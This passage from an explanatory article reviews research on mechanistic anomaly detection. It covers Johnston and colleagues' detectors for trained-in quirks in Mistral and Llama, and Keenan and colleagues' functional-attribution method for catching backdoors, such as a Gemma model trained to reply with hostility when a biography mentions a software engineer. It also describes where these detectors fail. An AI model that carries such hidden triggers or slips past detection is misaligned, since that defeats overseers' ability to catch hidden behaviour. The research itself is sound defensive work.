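| **Sentiment** | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Some detectors were perfect on addition, but none worked well on every task and model. Among detectors that used only trusted data, the best average across tasks was 0.85 for Mistral and 0.76 for Llama.

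Some low scores have explanations other than weak detectors. Llama never learned to treat Alice and Bob differently on the hemisphere questions, so there was no quirk to detect. It did learn the quirk for city populations, but the correct answer was always "true" for Alice's easier questions and always "false" for the hard ones in the test. This large, unintended change may have lowered the detectors' scores, although the detectors for Mistral worked despite it. The sentiment results are stronger evidence of a weakness in the detectors, because Llama had clearly learned that quirk.

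High scores can be misleading too. Mistral hardly learned the quirk for modular addition, but its detectors still averaged 0.88. They must have picked up some other difference between the prompts, perhaps the kind of name.

A typical detector for Mistral scored 0.84 on questions where Alice's and Bob's answers agreed and 0.81 where they disagreed. This supports looking inside the model, because the detectors didn't need a wrong answer to detect that something had changed. Trying more methods helped less than one might hope, because detectors that used internal values tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such detectors may be useful when little is at stake but aren't reliable enough for high-stakes uses.

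### Do two inputs depend on the same weights?

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, compare inputs by changing the model's weights slightly, many times over. After each change, they measure the loss on trusted inputs and on the new input. If two inputs depend on the same weights, their losses should tend to rise and fall together. Here is an invented example with four changes:

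| Weight change | Loss on trusted input | Loss on new input A | Loss on new input B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| **2** | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| **3** | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| **4** | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.30 |

Input A's loss follows the trusted input's loss exactly, so their correlation is 1. Input B's correlation with the trusted input is 0, so B looks anomalous. The real method makes 1,000 or more changes that keep the weights close to their trained values, then averages the correlations over many trusted inputs:

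score(x) = average over trusted inputs z of corr(loss(z), loss(x))

A new input has no verified answer, so the method measures loss against the model's original answer. A low score means the trusted inputs don't explain that answer well.

Keenan and colleagues mainly tested this on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. A backdoored image classifier might recognize most aeroplanes by their wings, but also label any picture with a certain pattern as an aeroplane. The researchers scored each defence on 25 combinations of backdoors and image datasets, based on how well it blocked the backdoor without harming ordinary accuracy. A score of 1 was perfect, and 0.5 meant no improvement. The best version that judged images one at a time averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best existing method. A version that compared all the test images with each other reached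 0.97. They chose the alarm threshold that gave each detector its best score, so results in practice would probably be lower.

The method also worked well on language models. In one test, Gemma 2 2B gave a hostile reply whenever the user's biography described a software engineer. The method had an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.76 for the best of the four other detectors. On Llama 3.1 8B with a simpler trigger, the method's AUROC was about 0.99.

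The method also distinguished Alice's arithmetic from Bob's perfectly, but this test was easier than the one Johnston and colleagues used. The test questions were no harder than the training questions, and there were only two names, so the method may have responded partly to the names. Some of the simpler detectors had also been perfect on arithmetic.

Two losses can rise and fall together even when the model uses different mechanisms on the two inputs. For example, a weight change that makes the label "aeroplane" less likely in general raises the loss on every picture with that label, however the model recognized each one. For this reason, when Keenan and colleagues compared all the images with each other, they excluded direct comparisons between images with the same predicted label.

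The method also detected images from a different source than the training data about as well as existing methods did. This is useful, but it doesn't clearly show that the method can tell which mechanism the model is using. A model that adds larger numbers with its old algorithm should pass the check even though the numbers are new. If a detector flags most unfamiliar inputs, it may be reacting to the inputs rather than to how the model processes them.

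The method is also slow. On Gemma 2 2B, it took about 12 seconds per input, while the other detectors took about 0.1 seconds. On Llama 3.1 8B, it took 26 seconds. Keenan and colleagues suggest using it as a second check on inputs that a faster detector has flagged. The method can work with a small set of trusted examples, and 50 images were enough in one experiment. But researchers have to trust the mechanisms that produced the model's answers on those examples as well as the answers themselves, which is difficult if they don't yet know how the model works.

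In both sets of experiments, the researchers mostly tried to detect behaviours deliberately trained into the model. In ARC's original proposal, Christiano also suggested testing detectors on differences that arise naturally. For example, when a language model writes a story in which a character gets a fact wrong, the model may not know the right answer, or it may know the answer but predict that the character won't. A detector given many examples of the first case would have to flag the second.
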